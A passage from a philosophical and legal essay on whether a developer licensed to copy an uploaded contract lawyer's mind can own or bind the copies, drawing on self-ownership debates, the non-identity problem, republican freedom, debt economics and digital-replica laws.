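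Even a fair share of the money would not make the signer's promise binding on the copy, since sending a stranger money doesn't oblige them to work. But the argument for binding copies assumes that the lawyer knows her copies well. If she does, the developer loses little by asking each one whether it agrees to the work when it wakes. A copy that agrees has made its own promise, provided the developer would have accepted a refusal.

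## Could a licensee own the copies?

A developer that owned its copies wouldn't need them to promise anything. A farmer who owns a cow and pays for the use of a neighbour's bull owns the calf without needing its consent. A developer with a licence to copy Hanson's contract lawyer might similarly reason that it owns the copies because it paid for permission to use her pattern, it owns the chips, and its engineers started the program.

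This reasoning conflicts with self-ownership. The following three claims can't all be true:

1. Every person owns herself.
2. People own whatever they make from things they own or have permission to use.
3. A developer with a licence can make a person by running an owned pattern on owned hardware.

Under the first claim the copy owns itself, but under the second and third the developer owns it. The developer and the copy can't both have the sole right to decide how the copy spends its day. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, calls the same puzzle about human children the paradox of universal self-ownership. Nobody seems to have applied it to licensed copies, so what follows about them is inference.

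### Mothers who own their children

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin used the puzzle against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). Nozick holds that people own their talents and labour because they own themselves, and that they can come to own unowned things by working on them. Okin replied that people are also products of work. *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory* (Andersson 2007) quotes her example of a woman who buys sperm or receives it as a gift, and can then make a baby "with no other resources than her body and its nourishment". She owns both, so by Nozick's principle she owns the baby. The blog post *formalising moller okin* (2008) explains that the mother gives her child neither to another person nor to himself, and keeps him as a slave. Okin offered this result as a reason to reject Nozick's theory.

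Andersson finds two gaps in the argument. Nozick seems to give self-ownership only to beings who can shape their lives by some overall plan. A baby can't do that, so his theory could allow mothers to own babies and adults to own themselves, which would be repugnant but not contradictory. The father also does part of the work, at conception and perhaps by feeding the mother, so she may not be the only maker.

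Neither gap applies to copies. A copy of the lawyer can plan its life from its first second, so there is no infancy during which a developer could own it without contradiction. Andersson accepts that a woman is the sole maker of her child if she buys the sperm, pays for the fertilisation and feeds the child without help. A licensee that has paid for the pattern and runs the copy on its own machines is in much the same position, so Okin's argument fits it better than it fits most mothers.

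Locke, whose theory of property Nozick adapted, denied that parents make their children in the sense that would give them ownership, because he thought a maker must understand and control the whole process. This test would keep Hanson's engineers from owning the uploads they make, since they copy a brain cell by cell without knowing how it thinks. But Andersson points out that it would also stop farmers from owning their crops and cattle. It would also make a copy's freedom depend on the state of neuroscience, since engineers who came to understand brains would own the people they copied.

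### Steiner's natural ingredient

Steiner first published his own solution in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). He thinks that a person's claim to own something they made is only as good as their claim to everything that went into it. Parents make a child with their labour, but also with genetic information that people inherited from creatures that were neither persons nor anybody's products. Steiner therefore counts this information as a natural resource, like land or oil. Parents' rights over a child then depend partly on the rule for natural resources, and he suggests that this rule can end their rights when the child becomes an adult capable of moral choice.

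If this solution applied to copies, the developer would gain nothing, because a copy is capable of moral choice as soon as it starts, and the developer's rights would expire then. But the solution is hard to reconcile with our assumption that the lawyer owns her whole pattern.

An upload does contain a natural ingredient, because genes that nobody made guided the growth of the brain that the engineers scanned. If those genes are still subject to a condition that limits what people may own, then the lawyer has never owned her pattern outright, and the public has a say in the terms on which she licenses it. If she does own it outright, she can license all of it, and no natural ingredient remains that could end the developer's title. So we have to give up either the assumption that she owns her pattern outright or the solution that relies on a natural ingredient.

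An AI that developers built without scanning anyone has no genes. Its chips contain silicon, which is a natural resource, but so is the iron in a car, and the car's owner doesn't lose his title to it after eighteen years. If the AI's owner must lose his title and the car's owner need not, the reason is presumably that the AI is a person, not that it contains a natural resource. Steiner adapted his argument in 1999 to allow for synthetic genetic information, but a mind with no genetic ancestry is even further from the human case. Philosophers dispute his solution even for human children. Katherine Curchin criticised it in 2007, and Steiner answered her in *Debate* (2008).

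### An exception for persons

Perhaps people own what they make unless they make a person. Woollard (2016) defends this answer in *I, Me, Mine*. Under what she calls the Fruit Principle, the owner of a tree owns its apples, and the owner of a cow and a bull owns their calf. She argues that without an exception for persons, this rule is absurd even for ordinary property. In one of her examples, a farmer's cows learn English and one of them hopes to study philosophy at university. In another, scientists use materials from a privately owned laboratory to build a conscious robot with its own idea of the life it would like to live. Saying that the scientists own the robot would be as absurd as saying that parents own their children. The absurdity therefore comes from the Fruit Principle, and we can keep the claim that people own their bodies.

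Woollard proposes that an owner has the fruits of her property unless she has given them up, someone else has a stronger title, or nobody can own things of that kind. A person's title to her own body is always the stronger one, except possibly when she has freely transferred it. This is partly because she acts through her body, the world acts on her through it, and much of how her life goes depends on what happens to it, so ranking anyone else's connection with it above hers would be disrespectful. She also needs control of her body to make plans, because nobody can seriously intend to finish a project if an owner may call her away at any time. A copy in a data centre could make the same complaint, since it can hardly plan to learn Greek if the developer may reassign all its waking hours.

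It is less obvious what a copy's body is. The copy acts through a program that runs on the developer's chips. If the chips were its body, it would come to own the servers just by running on them. Woollard, discussing transplants and artificial limbs, thinks we count an object as part of someone's body more readily when it is deeply integrated and other people's claims on it are weak. The copy can move to another machine, and the developer has a good claim to the chips, so by that standard the copy plausibly owns its running mind but not the hardware. The developer keeps the power that comes with owning the hardware, but that power doesn't amount to owning the copy.

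Woollard gives an example that is relevant to the pattern. A villain steals an organ from Pat, cooks it and feeds it to an unsuspecting victim, whose body uses the matter to heal a wound. Woollard thinks the scar tissue belongs to the person who has it, even though the matter came from Pat. Similarly, the lawyer may own the file that a copy came from, but the memories that the running copy uses are part of the copy, so she can't demand them back if she regrets the licence.

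Steiner objects to simply declaring that everyone owns herself. If the work of making and raising a child gives parents no title, he thinks someone could argue that other work gives no title either. He also thinks that he, not his three-year-old son, should be liable when the boy damages somebody's property, and that the declaration doesn't explain why. Woollard's version avoids the first difficulty because she grants that makers have a claim but holds that the person's own claim defeats it. The second difficulty doesn't arise for the lawyer's copies, which are adults from the start and can answer for the damage they do.

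Hicks (2015), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, argues that libertarians can avoid Okin's conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property, which many of them would find equally unacceptable. With copies, the developer may own everything on its disk until a copy starts, when something its machines have produced belongs to someone else, though the developer never agreed to give anything away. But the developer chose to start the copy, and could have kept all its property by leaving the file in storage. The philosopher A. John Simmons, whom Andersson quotes, mentions other work that doesn't make anyone the owner of a person, such as saving the life of an accident victim. The rescuer has put in the labour, but we don't say that the victim takes property from him by walking away.

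Andersson would go further and give self-ownership to potential moral subjects, including embryos. This could be a problem for digital minds, because a saved file might also count as a potential moral subject. A mind that archived itself every five minutes would produce more than 100,000 files a year, and might violate somebody's rights whenever it deleted one. Woollard finds it highly implausible that we owe duties to sperm or unfertilised eggs. If we likewise owe none to a file that nobody is running, the lawyer may delete her archive.

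The exception for persons removes one part of full ownership, the right to everything one's property produces. But the lawyer can still license the developer to start copies, and the developer can still profit from any work the copies agree to do.

### If nobody owned patterns

The conflict might also seem to disappear if no one can own a pattern. In a similar legal debate about genes, Simana asks whether genetic material and information should count as exclusively owned, and proposes a relational kind of self-ownership that comes with obligations to other people. A person's genes reveal something about her brothers and sisters, so it is odd to treat those genes as hers alone. It is just as odd to treat a pattern as one mind's alone once someone has copied it.

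This would defeat any claim by the lawyer to own her copies, but not the developer's claim. The developer still owns the hardware and does the work of starting the program. A sculptor owns the statue she carves of a politician, although nobody owns the politician's face. The developer would be better off, because it would no longer need the lawyer's permission. We therefore need the exception for persons whether or not anyone can own a pattern. Once we have it, the paradox gives us no reason to deny that the lawyer owns her pattern.

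### The price of a yacht

A developer could concede all this and still argue that its copies have no grounds for complaint, because if it couldn't make them serve, it wouldn't have started them and they would never have lived.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka invented a case that tests this defence. *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) describes a couple who want to buy a yacht for $50,000, so they agree to create a child who will be an evil man's slave. They know the contract is irrevocable once they sign it. The child is born and the man takes possession of him. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the boy grows up with a life worth living, as he would insist if asked. He doesn't wish he had never been born.

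The couple seem to have done something terrible, but it is hard to say how they have made the boy worse off. They had no other plan to conceive him, so if they had refused the money, he would not have existed.

Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) starts from the premise that slight differences in the conditions of conception are enough to produce a different person. Parfit's best-known example is a fourteen-year-old girl who wants a baby. We may want to tell her to wait for her child's sake, but if she waits, a different child will get the better start. Parfit also describes a community that uses up its natural resources and leaves its distant descendants much poorer. Conservation would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those descendants would never have existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of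 Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, these cases challenge the intuition that a choice can be wrong only if it is bad for someone.

Many philosophers give up that intuition and judge choices by how much well-being they produce, whoever enjoys it. On this view, the girl should wait because a later child would probably have a better life. But the view doesn't explain why it is wrong to create Kavka's slave. Hurley and Weinberg (2014) observe in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that creating a slave child changes how many people exist as well as who they are. His life is worth living, so it adds to total well-being, as does the couple's enjoyment of their yacht.

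Adding up well-being could lead to even stranger advice about copying. On the simplest theory of this kind, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant. A developer with enough hardware could quickly produce such a population by copying the lawyer, and on this theory the lawyer might deserve praise for permitting it.

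Kavka's own solution is to extend Kant's principle against treating a person merely as a means, so that it also forbids creating a person merely as a means. The couple break this rule because they create a son to pay for a boat. A lawyer who thinks only of her fee would break it too. Hanson's lawyer might not break it, even if she is glad of the money, because she also asks whether the copy will find its life worth living. The rule is harder to apply to a couple who are sincerely pleased to give their son a life but sell him anyway, since their affection doesn't seem to make the sale acceptable.

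### What else could have happened to this copy?

The master needs a separate defence from the couple's, because he can free the boy at any time and the boy would still be the same person. By keeping him, the master makes him worse off than he would be if freed.

Under a copying licence, the lawyer is in the couple's position and the developer is in the master's, except that the developer also starts the copies. When the developer decides whether to start a copy, it can say that the copy would otherwise not exist. Every day afterwards, it decides whether to let the copy leave, and it doesn't have to refuse for the copy to exist. If it refuses, the copy loses the free life it could have had from that day on.

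The developer will probably reply that it would never have started the copies if it had expected to lose them. This may be true, and fewer copies might exist if the law let them leave. But a father who had a son only because he needed a farmhand has no right to keep him on the farm, because the father's reasons for having him don't change what the son loses by staying.

The excuse is also weaker for copies than for children because a copy's identity seems less fragile. A child conceived a moment later would probably be somebody else. But the developer could have decided to let the copy choose its own work and still started it from the same file, on the same machine and at the same second, and it is hard to see why a different person would have woken up. If the pattern determines who the copy is, the developer could even have waited a year for better terms. The lawyer's defence is also weaker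 if the developer would have accepted a licence that left her copies free, because the same copies might then have had better lives, and she made things worse for them by signing the worse contract.

### Wrongs that leave the victim better off

But if the developer would have accepted no other terms, and the lawyer knew this when she signed, then her copies could not have had a better life. She may still have wronged them, if it is possible to wrong someone without making them worse off.

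James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can wrong someone even if it leaves him better off. In his example, an airline refuses to carry a passenger because of prejudice, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal saved the passenger's life, but it still wronged him. Hurley and Weinberg compare morality with the law of negligence, which protects certain interests of each person against everyone else. Someone who carelessly injures you is liable for the injury even if you gain something else from the accident. They hold that each person also has moral claims on others, and that violating one of these claims treats her as a mere thing, however well her life goes overall.

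Unlike the passenger, who existed before the airline refused him, the copies don't yet exist when the lawyer signs. Hurley and Weinberg think this difference matters little. If a company carelessly pollutes your drinking water and you fall ill, it can't defend itself by saying you were born after the pollution. The copies could similarly argue that the lawyer arranged for a buyer to take away their freedom, and that she ignored a claim belonging to whichever copies are eventually run.

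Parfit replies to this kind of view that people who owe their existence to a wrongful act may be glad it happened, and may therefore waive any claim they had against it. Hurley and Weinberg answer that being glad afterwards isn't the same as consenting, and shows only whether the person is better off existing despite the wrong. Kavka's slave, for example, can value his life and still resent the couple who sold him.

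Rahul Kumar reaches a similar conclusion from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. These principles concern kinds of people, such as parents and children, so we can state them without knowing who will be born. For Kumar, whether one person wrongs another depends on how they treat each other, not on whether the result is worse. Exposing someone to a risk, for example, can be wrong even if she comes to no harm.

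Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, accepts half of this. In an example borrowed from David Boonin, a doctor tells a woman called Wilma that if she conceives now, her child is more likely than usual to be incurably blind. Taking an inexpensive pill every day for two months before conceiving would reduce the risk to the average. Wilma finds this inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter Pebbles is blind and sometimes wishes she could see, but is happy to be alive. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a sighted son instead. Katz agrees that a contractualist principle can forbid what Wilma did, but denies that she wronged Pebbles. The actual Pebbles has to weigh her blindness against all the good things in a life she could not otherwise have had, and she could reasonably find her mother's choice justifiable.

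This objection is serious for anyone who says that the lawyer wronged her copies by signing. A copy that likes its life might reasonably accept her decision, since by hypothesis it would not otherwise have existed. Her act could still be wrong, as Wilma's could, but the copy might have no special complaint against her.

The objection is a much weaker defense of the developer. Nobody can give Pebbles sight once she exists, so she cannot have her life without her blindness, but the developer can free a copy by letting it leave. The copy can therefore be glad that the developer started it, and even accept that the lawyer signed, while reasonably rejecting what the developer does to it on the second day.

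### Sperm, eggs and files

People already take money for helping to create a person. In the United States, sperm banks pay donors and charge recipients, and women can sell their eggs. A buyer may own the sperm or egg, and will probably be the parent of any child who results, but neither she nor the donor owns the child. A higher price wouldn't change this, because no part of it pays for the child.

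Woollard's account explains how someone can own the materials without owning the person. She thinks that parents have limited ownership of an embryo before it is implanted. They may use it, donate it to another couple, have it respectfully destroyed or give it to medical research, and they may choose partly according to their own wishes. As the offspring develops, its interests increasingly limit what they may do, until they are trustees rather than owners. Copying involves no such gradual change. The developer may store the lawyer's file, delete it or never run it, but as soon as the developer starts a copy, that copy is an adult who owns herself.

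The comparison doesn't excuse every seller. An egg donor usually expects the recipients to bring up the child as their own. If she knew the buyer wanted a slave, she would be in much the same position as Kavka's couple, and it would hardly matter that she had sold only an egg. Likewise, if the lawyer knows what the developer means to do with the people it starts, she can't excuse herself by saying she sold only permission to copy a file.

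When the developer pauses a copy for the night and saves its state, the file contains the memories of someone who has worked there, made friends and perhaps asked to leave. That copy is more like a sleeping employee than an unused frozen egg, and the developer's licence from the lawyer does not make the developer the copy's owner.

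## What power would a licensee have over copies who own themselves?

Suppose the law forbids anyone to own a copy and lets every copy quit its job whenever it likes. A developer that has a licence to copy Hanson's contract lawyer, and a data centre to run the copies in, still decides:

- how many copies there are, and when to start more;
- which save each copy starts from, for example one from a cheerful spring or one from the month she feared losing her home;
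- what each copy wakes to, including the news it hears first, the people it can talk to and the work on offer;
- what hardware it runs on, at what speed and for how long;
- how much it owes for its own creation.

These decisions affect how much the right to quit is worth. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) writes that a worker's credible threat to quit has "massive distributional effects", meaning it largely determines how much of the value of her work she keeps. A law firm that loses an experienced lawyer has to find another, but a developer whose copy quits can start a replacement from the same save within minutes. The right to quit therefore stops the developer from forcing a copy to work but gives the copy little bargaining power.

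### Power that nobody uses

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends an idea of freedom that he traces to the Roman republic. On this view, a free person has no master. Pettit calls the opposite *domination*, which means being subject to another's will, even if the other person is benevolent and never interferes. A slave with a kindly master is dominated even if he does as he likes every day, because he can do so only with the master's permission.

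Pettit explains the difference with an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought a choice is free if every option is an open door. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut one. An employer who may fire people at will is such a doorkeeper, even if he has never fired anyone.

Suppose the developer may stop hosting a copy at a day's notice, but has never done so. The copy wants to represent a client who is suing the developer, and nobody has told it not to. By Pettit's standard, the copy is still not free to take the case, because it can do so only while the developer chooses to keep hosting it.

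Domination comes in degrees, which Pettit says depend on whether the power is lasting or, like a mugger's, relies on momentary luck, and on how much its holder would lose by using it. A copy that could move to another host within hours is much less exposed than one whose host is also its creditor and only client. Pettit also offers an informal test: whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A copy that could be evicted after one missed payment would probably fail this test.

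Critics object that power of this kind is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports their examples of a strong neighbour who could overpower us and a carer who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. One critic, Friedman, would therefore count only actual or attempted interference as domination. On her view, a developer that treats its copies well doesn't dominate them. A common reply is that a power matters only if its holder could use it without risking a penalty, and the neighbour would risk prison.

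If that reply is right, a law against killing copies would considerably limit the developer's power, but it might still let the developer end a hosting contract. A penalty also deters people only if someone is likely to notice the offence. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people could imprison, mistreat or copy minds inside a computer without anyone outside seeing it, so they think society must be able to monitor privately owned machines. They suggest sending in a digital mind that could inspect everything, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit to protect the occupants' privacy.

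### Living on five a day

Debt gives the developer more power over its copies. Suppose a copy earns 100 a day from outside clients. It pays the developer 70 for hardware and 25 towards the debt for its creation, and keeps 5. If the developer starts more copies and the wage falls to 96, the copy keeps 1, and if the wage falls to 94, it can't pay what it owes.

The developer controls the number of copies, so it also has some control over the wage. Suppose it starts with 1,000 copies, every additional 250 copies lower the wage by 1, and each copy costs the developer 80 a day, including a share of the licence fee.

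| Copies | Wage | What each copy keeps | Developer's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 15,000 |
| 2,000 | 96 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 2,500 | 94 | Nothing, and it falls 1 further behind each day | 35,000 |

A creditor does not always gain by making sure that its debtors can pay. In this example, the developer earns more from 2,500 copies who are falling behind than from any number who can pay in full. It makes 14 a day on each copy instead of 15, but it has more copies.

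The missing 1 a day costs the developer very little but gives it a lot of discretion. The developer can overlook the arrears of agreeable copies and collect from those who complain. Pettit lists lenders' advantage over debtors among the lasting inequalities that expose people to domination.

If a copy runs out of money, Hanson writes, someone may "evict" it from its brain and body. He thinks many people would regard this as death. Others might consider it not much worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk, since an earlier saved version survives and they lose only what has happened since. He expects competition to favour minds with the second attitude. That attitude is easier to understand in a copy that has run for an hour than in one that has spent ten years making friends.

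A copy might first try to economise. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson suggests that uploads who fall on hard times could remain free by running more slowly, since the cost of hardware is roughly proportional to speed. But slowing down doesn't reduce what the copy owes. At half speed, a copy that would have earned 94 a day earns 47 and pays 35 for hardware, but it still owes 25, so it is short by 13 instead of 1. Without the debt, it would have kept 12.

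Competition between developers might not help either. On these figures, a single developer would stop at 3,000 copies, because each new one reduces what it can collect from the others. If many developers held licences, each would ignore most of this effect, because it would fall on other developers' copies. Together they would add copies until there were 6,000 and the wage had fallen to 80, where a new copy no longer covers its costs.

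Nobody would then control the wage. But the Encyclopedia describes a tradition of *labour republicans* who thought workers could still be unfree, because a worker who can refuse any particular boss may be unable to refuse them all. Pettit holds that conditions like these make it easy for particular people and companies to dominate others, while some other philosophers think the social structure itself can dominate people. The copy faces the same practical difficulty on both accounts, because even if it is free to change hosts, it has to find one that will accept it while it is in debt.

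### Would a developer gain anything from slavery?

Caplan and Hanson argued on their blogs in 2016 about how employers would treat uploads. Caplan predicted that a large majority would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks most people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would not protect it, and employers would choose docile people to scan. A docile slave is more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening him. Slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them docile, and Caplan thinks copying would achieve the same result faster.

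Caplan also thinks that, apart from law and morality, the only selfish reason employers have not to treat workers as slaves is that they don't know how much each worker can do. An employer could find out by starting a few dozen copies of a worker, giving them life-or-death incentives to excel, and seeing what they achieved. It could then demand the same from every other copy and threaten them with horrible pain if they fell short. Caplan doubts that uploads would be conscious, so he considers this a great outcome for humans.

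We have assumed that the law forbids the slavery, and it would presumably forbid the torture too. The developer could still license a docile person and test how much her copies can earn. If a copy can earn 100 a day without breaking down, the developer learns that it can charge her 95.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that he never claimed uploads would not be slaves, only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be. He thinks research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help mainly with routine physical work. Employers who want people to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others mostly rely on other methods. He expects uploads to resemble the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that torture would improve their work.

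In his longer reply, Hanson distinguishes four arrangements. Under *full control*, someone else decides nearly everything a worker does and enforces it with pain, as on a plantation or a galley. Under *mixed control*, the worker decides many details and keeps some of what she earns. Under *debt*, she owes payments but mostly chooses her own job and home. Under *ransom*, she or her associates buy back the rights over her. Hanson thinks full control would be inefficient for most jobs in an upload economy because those jobs are complex and depend on motivation, so employers would do better with free or indebted workers. He also expects slavery to be unprofitable because low wages leave an owner very little to take.

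An owner who took everything from the copy in our example would gain 5 a day at a wage of 100 and only 1 at a wage of 96, and would have to pay for guards out of that. But slavery adds so little because rent and debt already take 95 a day. Hanson writes that for typical jobs "Debt should be good enough", and he reports that most slavery today is some form of debt bondage. He also says that the harder it is for someone under mixed control to change jobs, the more she resembles a slave. By that test, a copy whose debt keeps it with one host is closer to slavery than its legal status suggests.

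Hanson's history is also less reassuring than he suggests. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects several of his claims. Hanson put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but Hansen gives figures from 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hanson suggested that failed credit markets might explain why owners there didn't convert slaves into debtors, though he thought it more plausible that full control suited plantations. Hansen points out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which people used to buy slaves. So good access to credit doesn't by itself replace slavery with debt.

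Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status* argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must have expected decent treatment, unless someone scanned them against their will. This is a reason to think that early uploads would get promises of decent treatment, but it doesn't show that anybody would keep those promises once the copies were running.

Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery and someone enslaved even one productive upload, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. He thinks the outcome would then depend on how many jobs slaves do more efficiently than free workers, and he expects there to be few. He seems to be right that torture is a poor way to get good legal advice, but Caplan's argument about docility doesn't depend on torture. Hanson replies that docility tends to go with neuroticism, which makes people less productive, as well as with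 agreeableness. But that is only true on average, and a developer choosing someone to copy needs only one person who is docile, calm and good at her job.

### One very willing lawyer

Bostrom and Shulman's warning about an unusually compliant individual rests on the same fact. A developer can look for someone who already agrees instead of engineering her consent. Suppose 10,000 contract lawyers have become uploads, and one of them would happily work twelve hours a day and keep very little of what she earned. If nobody could copy her, she would fill one job and the others would go on bargaining as before. Once she agrees to copying, copies of her can fill every job in the trade.

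Hanson expects uploads to keep copying themselves until wages fall to the lowest they will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers would then, he thinks, be copies of one upload. He thinks investors would speed this up by seeking out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because such people would be the most likely to repay their loans.

Each of these copies might truthfully say that it had agreed to its terms and liked its work. Bostrom and Shulman still call the result an exploited underclass. Pettit's account of freedom helps explain how willing workers could belong to one. He endorses Berlin's objection to the idea that people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they prefer. If that were so, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Similarly, a copy isn't free just because it never wants to leave its host.

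But its contentment is some evidence of how well its life is going, and the best defence of large-scale copying rests on this. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that uploads on low wages need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness or pain, and that most of them would think it good to be what they are. If he is right, a ban on such copying would prevent millions of lives that the uploads living them would have valued.

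This defence works well against anyone who wants to ban copying for the copies' own sake. A copy that keeps 1 a day and is glad to be alive has no reason to wish we had prevented its existence. But the non-identity problem also weakens the case against a ban. If we never start the copy, nobody misses out, so the lost lives count against a ban only if adding happy people to the world is good. Even then, as with Kavka's slave, a life worth living doesn't excuse what the developer does to the copy once it is running.

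Hanson also argues that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the uploads' own point of view, because by choosing to copy themselves they show that they prefer many poorer copies to one richer one. This may be true of uploads who make their own copies. But under a licence, the developer decides how many copies to make, so the low wage reflects the developer's preferences. The existing copies might well have preferred fewer competitors.

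### Workers and voters who signed nothing

Domination and debt harm the copies, and they could harm even a single copy that had no effect on anyone else's wages. Large-scale copying can also harm people who are not copies, even if every copy is debt-free and can leave at any time.

The most obvious losers are other people in the same trade. In the example, a human contract lawyer who earned 100 a day before the developer expanded earns 94 afterwards, if she keeps her job. The original lawyer is in the same position, apart from her fee. Their clients gain because they pay less for the same work. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, and thinks most humans could gain overall if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads. But he admits many people may not spread their investments this way, and someone whose only valuable asset is her training would lose most of what she has.

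Copying could also harm existing voters. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. In a city with 400,000 voters, a developer could win every election by starting 500,000 copies of someone who shares its views on taxing data centres. It would not need to bribe or threaten the copies.

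Changing the voting rule could create new problems. Hanson thinks one vote per upload would work badly, and considers weighting each upload's vote by the speed at which it runs. But if developers set their copies' speeds, they would also decide how much each copy's vote counts. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. That might work, but it would take power away from copies who had no part in the offence.

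Their second reason for regulating reproduction is the cost of a safety net. Suppose a state has 1 billion a year to support people who can't support themselves, and 100,000 people need it, so each gets 10,000. If a developer goes bankrupt and leaves a million copies without income, the same budget gives everyone about 909. Human populations grow slowly enough for a state to anticipate such a problem, but a population of copies could grow this much in a week.

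The third reason is that a company or a government that starts copies for its own purposes may not care about them at all, whereas parents usually care about their children. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, whether because others would treat them badly or because of how the minds are made.

Hanson prefers a tax to a ban. He thinks a ban in one country would only delay copying until another country allowed it, and that a tax could compensate the people who lose their livelihoods. He expects politicians to face pressure to go further, since voters who already object to foreign competition would object even more to "machine-people". But he notes that if we count each copy separately, the tax would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

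In the example, where 2,000 copies each keep 1 a day, a daily tax of 2 per copy would put all of them into arrears. The state could instead collect the full 4,000 a day from the developer, which would still have 26,000 a day. But the developer sets the rent, so it could recover the tax from the copies unless something limited what it could charge.

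## What terms could make a copying licence acceptable?

Besides taxing developers, a government can decide which copying contracts its courts will enforce, and it doesn't have to enforce all of them or none. The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that once the law has decided who holds a right, it must also decide how to protect it. They describe three ways:

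- A *property rule* lets other people have the right only if the holder agrees to sell it, at a price she accepts.
- A *liability rule* lets other people take or destroy it without her agreement, as long as they pay a value that a public body sets.
- An *inalienability rule* forbids the transfer even when the buyer and the seller both want it.

The law protects most rights with a mixture of property, liability and inalienability rules. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a man who may refuse to sell his house to a neighbour, but the government can take it if it pays him, and he can't make a valid sale while drunk. An inalienability rule may forbid a sale "under some or all circumstances", so a right can be inalienable in part. The law could let Hanson's contract lawyer license a hundred copies and still refuse to recognise an assignment of her copying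 right, or any licence she signed while running on the buyer's hardware.

A liability rule would let a developer copy her without asking if it paid a standard fee. Calabresi and Melamed favour such rules where bargaining is likely to fail. In one of their examples, a town would pay $10 million for a park on land that its thousand owners value at $8 million, but the sale falls through because too many owners hold out for more. A developer that wants a contract lawyer needs only one person's agreement and can ask someone else if she refuses. A court could estimate the market price of her pattern, but not how much it matters to her that no stranger has her memories. A property rule, which would require her consent, therefore seems better for ordinary copying, perhaps with some sales forbidden.

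Calabresi and Melamed's main reason for forbidding a sale is harm to third parties. If a landowner plans to sell to a polluter, his neighbours could in principle pay him not to, but there are too many of them to organise. The state can tax the sale, or ban it if no one would pay a tax large enough to cover the harm. When the lawyer licenses a thousand copies of herself, other contract lawyers are in the neighbours' position. Her copies can't bargain with her at all, because they don't exist when she signs.

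Calabresi and Melamed also compare some restrictions to Ulysses tying himself to the mast. A mind who fears that her host will catch her in a weak moment might welcome a law that voids any assignment of the right to copy her, since nobody would gain by pressing her to sign one. But they warn that bans also redistribute wealth, and that a protective reason can hide this. A ban on selling babies, for example, makes people who could cheaply produce them poorer. If a guild of human contract lawyers campaigned against copying and said it was protecting the copies, we should ask how much its members stood to gain.

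### What performers can sign away

Lawmakers have begun to restrict contracts for *digital replicas*, which are computer-generated versions of a person's voice or appearance that are realistic enough for others to recognise her. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, which began as a bill called AB 2602, makes a replica clause in a contract for services unenforceable only if it meets three conditions together:

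1. The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. It doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. (A vague clause can still survive if the uses fit the contract and the character of the original recording.)
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a document she signed, nor a union whose agreement expressly covers replicas.

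The California section applies to new performances from 1 January 2025 and leaves the rest of the contract in force. It sets no limit on how long a permission may last. New York enacted a substantially identical law in December 2024, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If we extended the California section to copying, it would protect a mind from signing in ignorance, but it would also uphold an assignment that covered her own restarts, as long as her lawyer had negotiated the assignment.

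The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would also limit what people can agree to. It would give each person a property right over digital replicas of her voice and appearance, which she could license but not assign during her lifetime. The committee's version adds that she can't lose the right through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order. A licence from a living adult could last ten years at most, and would need her signature and a reasonably specific description of the uses. A minor's licence could last five years at most, and would need a court's approval. These limits on licences don't apply where a union agreement that addresses replicas governs the licence.

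The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act in June 2026 (Manfredi 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*), but it is not yet law. The head of a large talent agency is still urging Congress to pass it (TheWrap, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The bill's ban on assignment and its ten-year limit match the US Copyright Office's 2024 advice, summarised in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Recommends Unassignable Federal Right to Digital Replicas* (2024).

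The bankruptcy clause would stop a host from seizing the right to copy a digital mind who owed it money. The ban on assignment would give her less protection, because the bill still allows exclusive licences. While it lasted, a ten-year exclusive licence with no exception for upkeep would give the buyer the same power over the lawyer's restarts as an assignment. *NO FAKES Act Introduced in Senate*, Right of Publicity Roadmap's critique of the 2024 version of the bill, welcomes the limits but warns that, for human performers, broad licences could still "dangerously limit a person's control over their own voice and likeness".

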